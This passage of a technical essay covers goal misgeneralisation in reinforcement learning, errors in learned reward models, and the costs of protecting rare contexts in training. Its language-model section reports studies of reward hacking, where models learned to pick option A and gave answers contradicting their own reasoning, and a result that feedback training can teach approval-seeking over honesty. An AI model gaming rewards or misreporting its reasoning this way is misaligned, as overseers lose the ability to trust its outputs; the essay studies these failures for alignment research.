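The share of distinguishing levels that an agent needs in order to learn the right goal depends partly on how conspicuous the wrong goal is. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input contained six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used only one copy of each, ordinary training was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Extra copies of the dish's position made ordinary training much more likely to go wrong but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

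Brown and Young (2026) studied these preferences directly in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour, some with one goal and some with two in succession, and then let them choose between pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. But colour had more influence in a similar test by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

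The order of training mattered too. Brown and Young found that agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second one, even if the second goal did not share those features. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned to value the second goal's new feature much less. An agent that has already learned to go to the corner may therefore be slow to learn about cheese. However, these experiments did not vary how rare each situation was.

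### How regret-based training fails

An adversary that only replays levels can't replay one it hasn't encountered. As α fell, the regret-based methods found fewer distinguishing levels, and most of them eventually learned the wrong goal. But even at α = 0, ACCEL succeeded if its edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. This makes ACCEL less dependent on the original mixture, but someone still has to include the right kind of edit.

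The other main difficulty is estimating regret. Outside small mazes, developers rarely know the best achievable return, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a practical estimate, which is the highest return ever achieved in a level minus the agent's current average there. If the mouse has always ignored the cheese in some maze, both numbers are zero. The estimated regret is then zero as well, and the maze looks as if the mouse had mastered it. (DRATS can make the same mistake when it uses the best return so far as its target.)

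In Keys and Chests, this estimate made ACCEL worse than ordinary training. The levels that mattered had many keys and few chests, and an agent that gathers keys is unlikely to get a high return in them by chance, so the estimates there stayed too low. ACCEL also copies levels, which seems to have made the problem worse by filling its store with levels that the estimate wrongly favoured.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose an estimate of regret that uses the critic. Roughly, if the critic's forecast reaches 0.9 during an attempt but the agent ends with 0.2, the agent could probably have achieved a better return. They tested the estimate in mazes where a locked door occasionally blocks the only route and the agent must first find a key. A replay method did very badly with older estimates, but with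 the new one it was the best of the existing approaches. A generator that builds each maze as the agent explores it did better still, especially when the mazes were larger.

These locked mazes are rare and hard, but they don't set one goal against another. The new estimate might miss a maze that does, because it scores any level the agent has never solved as zero. This rule keeps impossible levels out of training, but a maze where the mouse always goes to the wrong place would also score zero.

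### The same ambiguity in language models

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created a similar ambiguity for ten language models. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained the models with GRPO, rewarding the correct letter and the required format. In one version of the training data, the correct answer was always option A, so solving the problem and choosing A earned the same reward. In the other, they shuffled the options.

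On new questions with shuffled options, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on the first version chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, which is close to chance. When trained on shuffled options, it chose A 33% of the time and got about 67% right. Some models, including the larger Qwen2.5 models, resisted the bias toward A, so the outcome again depended on more than the training data.

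Many of the wrong answers did not come from a loss of mathematical ability. An AI judge found that in 66% of responses from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the reasoning supported the correct answer but the model chose a wrong option. The figure was 19% under a stricter check for the correct number at the end of the reasoning.

Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with shuffled options. This restored some of them, but in two of its three runs the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still chose A for about 84% of 50 questions on other subjects. Together with Brown and Young's results, this suggests that developers should include distinguishing examples from the start instead of adding them later. It doesn't show how many they need, because the experiment compared only data in which the correct answer was always A with data in which it was B, C or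 D about 75% of the time.

### If the reward is wrong in the rare situations

The guarantee for minimax regret requires a correct reward in the distinguishing levels. A program supplies that reward in the mazes, but a language model's reward often comes from a reward model, which may itself have learned those cases poorly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in these unusual cases.

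Reward models can confuse goals in the same way as agents. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) explicitly compares this confusion to CoinRun. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that irrelevant features, noisy preferences and missing information could make a reward model more likely to learn the wrong reward. Policies trained on such a model moved into situations unlike those it had learned from, where it gave them high scores but their true rewards were low.

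Suppose nearly all the preference pairs for a reward model came from mazes with the cheese in the corner, and the model learned to give a reward of 1 for reaching the corner and 0 for anything else. In a maze with the cheese elsewhere, a mouse that correctly goes to the cheese has a measured regret of about 1. The adversary therefore selects more of these mazes, and the mouse learns to ignore the cheese. Training for average reward would use the same wrong rewards, but on only 1% of its levels.

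A reward model that is usually right can also cause problems. If it is right in 90% of the distinguishing mazes, a mouse that always takes the shortest path to the cheese has no measured regret in that 90% and high measured regret in the other 10%. The adversary will therefore concentrate on the mazes where the reward model is wrong. As the agent gets better at the true goal, a larger share of its measured regret comes from errors in the reward.

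Suppose the learned and true returns of every policy differ by at most δ in every level. Then a policy within ε of the minimax regret for the learned reward can fall short of the best true return by up to ε + 2δ. Since δ is the largest error in any level, good average accuracy isn't enough for the guarantee. A reward model that neglects rare contexts could have a small average error but a large δ.

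*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to predict what the evaluator will approve instead of to be honest, even if every evaluation in training was correct. The two goals would lead to different behaviour only in cases where the evaluator would be wrong, and feedback in those cases would reward predicting approval over honesty.

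Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels and encourage the agent to act safely there. Developers could also have people check the levels an adversary selects most often before training on them further. High measured regret means either the agent or the reward model is wrong, and only an independent judgement can show which.

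## What does protecting rare contexts cost?

Protecting a rare context can require annotators' time, computing power and private information about users, and it can reduce accuracy in common contexts. That accuracy doesn't always have to fall, and when it does, the loss is sometimes much smaller than the rare context's gain.

### When common contexts have to lose

Zhao and colleagues call a change to a reward model a *Pareto improvement* if it makes at least one group better off and no group worse off. If a group's loss measures how well the model serves it, this means

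L_g(new) ≤ L_g(old) for every group g, and L_g(new) < L_g(old) for at least one

A model is *Pareto efficient* if no change to it can reduce one group's loss without increasing another's. A model that truly minimises the average training loss is Pareto efficient on its training data, since any such change would lower the average further. Reducing the rare group's training loss must then increase some other group's. Improving predictions for the rare group without worsening them for others requires something else, such as finishing training that stopped too early, generalising better to new pairs, enlarging the model, or adding data or missing inputs.

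Hidden conflicts force a trade-off. In the earlier example of users split 90:10 between two answers, any change in the margin that lowers one group's loss raises the other's.

Limited capacity also forces a trade-off, but a small loss on the common task can bring a large gain on the rare one. In the earlier example, the model had room for six features and used them all for the common task. Replacing one with the rare task's strongest feature would capture 61% of the rare task, while the common task would lose only 1.7%.

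A fixed annotation budget works similarly. Suppose each group learns only from its own pairs, and its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. Starting from 9,800 common pairs and 200 rare ones, collecting 800 fewer common pairs and 800 more rare ones would cut the rare group's error by 55% and raise the common group's by 4%.

A model can improve on rare contexts without getting worse on common ones if it has spare capacity or if much of what it must learn is the same across contexts. The multilingual Nemotron model improved in English as well as in other languages, and PAFO raised the minority's accuracy without lowering the majority's.

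### Levelling down

A gap between groups can also close because the better-off group gets worse. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this *levelling down* in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They are concerned with losses that narrow the gap without helping the worse-off group.

| | Common context | Rare context | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
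| Pareto improvement | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Trade-off | 86% | 75% | 11 points |
| Levelling down | 75% | 60% | 15 points |

Levelling down looks as good as the Pareto improvement if we compare only the gaps, and the trade-off looks best. Whether the trade-off's 4-point loss is justified depends on whether the rare context could have reached 75% without it. Worst-group accuracy neither rewards nor penalises levelling down, since it is 60% in both the first and last rows.

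Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down can rarely be justified in practice. In cancer screening, for example, missing more cancers in one group does not help patients in another.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, found that a common form of reweighting can make the smaller group worse off. They simulated 3,000 datasets in which a classifier predicts an event such as an illness. The minority made up 20% of the people, and the event affected 13.5% of the minority and 10% of the majority. The method weights each person by

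(group's share × outcome's share) / (share with both that group and that outcome)

The event affects 10.7% of people overall, so a minority member who has it gets a weight of 0.107 / 0.135, or 0.79, while a majority member who has it gets 1.07. The weights make the outcome independent of the group in the training data, which moves each group's predictions towards the overall rate. The majority largely determines that rate, so the minority's predictions move further.

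With a logistic regression classifier, reweighting lowered the share of the minority predicted to have the event from 12.6% to 11.1%. The classifier missed 36.8% of the minority's real cases, up from 30.7%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. The gap between the groups' miss rates narrowed from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but 74% of that narrowing came from the rise in the minority's miss rate. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. The minority also did worse with the five other kinds of classifier.

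When the minority had a lower event rate than the majority (7% against 10%), the same method reduced the minority's missed cases by 11.2 points and raised the majority's by 2.0. Ionescu and colleagues add that reweighting may correct an error if the data undercount a group's cases, as could happen with postpartum depression among women who are screened for it less often.

These results don't carry over directly to Bradley–Terry training, because preference pairs have no positive class. They are more relevant to a safety filter that approves or rejects responses, where raising a language's weight could change which errors its speakers face.

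### Guarding against every shift

Group labels are unnecessary if training protects against any sufficiently small change in the mixture. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) applied this idea to explicit reward models. They minimized the highest Bradley–Terry loss on any mixture within distance ρ of the training data. They measured distance by *total variation*, the share of the total weight that must move to turn one mixture into the other.

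For each batch, their algorithm finds the weights within this distance that give the highest loss, then updates the model with those weights. In a batch of 16 pairs, each normally has 6.25% of the weight. With ρ = 0.2, the algorithm moves 20% of the total weight from the pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest loss, which then has 26.25%. With ρ = 1.0, that pair gets all the weight.

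Mandal and colleagues trained gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, on 400,000 preference pairs and tested it on RewardBench. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard errors from five runs.

| Training | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 96.5 ± 0.2 | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 81.0 ± 0.2 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 96.6 ± 0.1 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
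| ρ = 0.2 | 97.1 ± 0.3 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 80.9 ± 0.3 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| ρ = 0.4 | 87.2 ± 2.6 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 71.2 ± 2.8 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
| ρ = 1.0 | 60.6 ± 12.2 | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 48.2 ± 9.2 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

At ρ = 0.2 the average rose by 0.6 points, which is within the variation between runs. Accuracy on Chat-Hard, the weakest subset, fell by a much clearer 2.5 points, even though the method is meant to protect against bad cases. The gain in reasoning came mostly from one mathematics subset, which rose from 47.7% to 61.7% in a single run.

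The guarantee covers only mixtures of the training pairs. If few of those pairs resemble Chat-Hard, reweighting them cannot prepare the model for it. Chat-Hard includes adversarial pairs, and accuracy below 50% suggests that the model had learned to prefer some feature of the wrong answers.

Results for large ρ also varied greatly. The five-run mean at ρ = 1.0 was 46.4%, but another reported run scored 73.4%, so extreme robustness seems to make training unreliable rather than always bad. In a single run with the larger Mistral-7B, setting ρ = 0.2 lowered the average from 79.3% to 78.8% and Chat-Hard from 61.4% to 56.1%.

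The best radius also depends on the method. When Mandal and colleagues applied the same idea to DPO with gemma-2b-it, accuracy on data like the training data rose steadily with the radius, from 60.9% with plain DPO to 64.5% at ρ = 1.0. On one of the two tests with different data, accuracy peaked at ρ = 0.8 and fell below plain DPO at larger radii.

### Worst-case loss and worst-case regret

An older experiment shows how much of the cost comes from the choice of worst case. In *Balancing Average and Worst-case Accuracy in Multitask Learning*, Michel, Ruder and Yogatama (2021) trained language models on about 40 languages, with 55 times as much data for English as for Yorùbá. They measured *perplexity*, e raised to the mean loss per token. Because some languages are inherently harder to predict, they also calculated how much higher each language's perplexity was than that of a model trained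 on that language alone.

| Training | Worst perplexity | Average excess over separate models | Worst excess over separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shares | 135.5 | 358% | 1,171% |
| Equal shares | 48.7 | 128% | 198% |
| Group DRO | 35.1 | 143% | 287% |
| Group DRO on excess loss | 50.7 | 127% | 169% |
| Lookahead DRO | 55.5 | 126% | 192% |

Group DRO had the lowest worst perplexity because it concentrated on inherently difficult languages. Other languages did worse as a result, and both the average and worst-case excess were higher than with equal shares. Using excess loss instead gave the best worst-case excess without raising the average, but it required training 39 additional models.

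Lookahead DRO, which Michel and colleagues proposed, avoids the extra models. It uses the similarity between tasks' gradients to predict how training on one task will change the loss on the others, then chooses the task weights that should minimize the highest task loss after the next step. If the worst task has stopped improving, the method spreads the weight evenly across tasks.

In a separate test with 20 image tasks and a small network, lookahead DRO matched group DRO's worst-task accuracy without lowering average accuracy. The differences between methods shrank as the network grew, as one would expect if much of the trade-off came from limited capacity.

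Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make a similar change when training a policy with an unreliable reward model. Suppose the model's scores for the responses to a prompt could be wrong by a total of δ. Standard robust training maximises the lowest reward the policy could then earn:

Σ πᵢrᵢ − δ × (the largest πᵢ)

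where πᵢ is the probability of response i and rᵢ is its score. The penalty depends on how concentrated the policy is, but not on which response it favours. Wang and colleagues instead minimise the policy's worst-case regret, which is the same, apart from a constant, as maximising

Σ πᵢrᵢ − (the largest value of rᵢ − δπᵢ)

Suppose three responses score 2, 1 and 0, and δ is 2. The policy that maximizes worst-case value gives the first two responses a probability of 50% each, even though the reward model scores the first higher. The policy that minimizes worst-case regret gives them 75% and 25%, so it still hedges against mistakes but makes more use of the model's ranking.

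The experiments used a policy with 0.5 billion parameters and measured its improvement over the starting policy with a second reward model. The best average improvement was 1.43 with the regret-based method, 1.27 with GRPO and 0.79 with standard robust training. A simpler version of the regret-based method reached only 1.17, so the lead over GRPO depends on refinements such as allowing for larger reward errors as the policy moves away from its starting point. The extra computation was negligible compared with generating and scoring the responses.

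These are averages over prompts, so they don't show whether rare contexts benefited. Wang and colleagues also prove that if the reward model ranks every response correctly, their objective yields at least as much true reward as the worst-case-value objective. That condition is least likely to hold in a context the reward model has neglected.

### Labels, privacy and noise

Methods that protect named groups need labels showing which examples belong to each group. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that these labels are often available only for a small validation set, and that inferring the rest requires an extra training stage and more computation.

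Group labels also create a privacy risk, because a record of a user's dialect, religion or illness could leak, and members of a small group are easier to identify. Keeping the labels out of the deployed system reduces this risk, but developers still need some labelled examples to check for neglect. Labelling only a small set of examples, from people who have agreed to it, would expose fewer users than labelling everyone.

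Giving rare contexts extra weight also magnifies the effect of mistakes in their labels. In the earlier mixture of 980 common and 20 rare pairs, one mislabelled rare pair gets 2.5% of the total weight when the groups are weighted equally, compared with 0.1% in ordinary training. Methods that emphasise high losses are especially at risk, as the example of reversed labels showed. Jo and colleagues found that even a method designed to handle label noise did much worse when the noise was concentrated in minority groups.

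One method compares each training example with a small validation set that has reliable labels and known groups. It gives more weight to examples that resemble the groups needing protection, regardless of their loss. This worked well on classifiers, but the validation set must contain enough correctly labelled examples from the rare groups.

Methods based on loss can still work when labels are noisy. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that emphasising high-loss images still worked better than emphasising random ones when 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. The paper attributes this to mislabelled images having erratic losses, while the losses of examples from under-represented groups stay high throughout training. A reward model trained for one epoch sees each pair only once, so its developers can't use this difference.

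Protecting against noisy preference data can cause neglect of rare contexts. *PORT* (2026) describes methods that limit the influence of outlying preference pairs or reduce the weight of pairs that are probably corrupted. A sincere but unusual preference can look like an outlier, so these methods may suppress pairs that worst-group training would emphasise. Collecting more data may not settle which pairs are errors, since *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that human preferences are inherently noisy.

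### Who counts as a group

Someone also has to decide which contexts to protect, and that decision affects the other contexts' shares. With equal weights, four languages get 25% each. If a developer splits one of them into three dialects, making six groups, the dialects together get 50% and each of the other languages falls to 16.7%.

Groups that nobody lists may get no protection. A reward model could be accurate for older users and for Indonesian speakers but inaccurate for older Indonesian speakers. Listing every combination would create many tiny groups with noisy measurements and extreme weights. It seems more sensible to list contexts where people plausibly need different things or where mistakes are serious, and to search the remaining errors for groups the list missed.

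### When is neglect acceptable?

Accepting some neglect is most defensible when mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct. If a reward model slightly undervalues rhyming answers, a user can ask again, and the annotators' time may do more good elsewhere. Insisting on the best possible result for the worst group could also use most of the budget on a context that barely improves.

Average accuracy is a poor guide when a single error can do serious harm. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that if fewer than 1% of people have a certain cancer, a classifier that always predicts "no cancer" is over 99% accurate but misses everyone who has it. A reward model that usually scores medical advice correctly could still favour a reassuring answer about a child's first seizure, and the resulting harm might be irreversible.

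Weighting errors by their harm resolves part of this disagreement. Suppose an error causes one unit of harm in a context with 5% of requests and 1,000 units in a context with 0.1% of requests. Lowering the error rate by 10 percentage points in the first context prevents 0.005 units of harm per request, averaged over all requests. The same reduction in the second prevents 0.1 units, which is 20 times as much, even though that context is 50 times rarer.

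This calculation still leaves out who is affected by the errors. Small failures can add up if the same dialect speakers encounter them every day, even if each one is easy to correct. Correction also depends on someone noticing the problem, and a small group makes few complaints. In reinforcement learning, neglecting a few situations can lead an agent to learn the wrong goal, which may cause harm well beyond those situations.

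Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting minimum acceptable standards for every group instead of requiring equal results. For a reward model, this could mean maximising average accuracy while keeping each context above a minimum that depends on the stakes. Once every context meets its minimum, further effort can go wherever it helps most. If a high-stakes context can't meet its minimum, developers could have people check the responses there instead of relying on the reward model.

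A strict minimum takes many test pairs to verify. A reward model has to rank about 300 independent pairs without a mistake before we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%. For 0.1%, it has to rank about 3,000, which may be more pairs than anyone has collected from the rare context.
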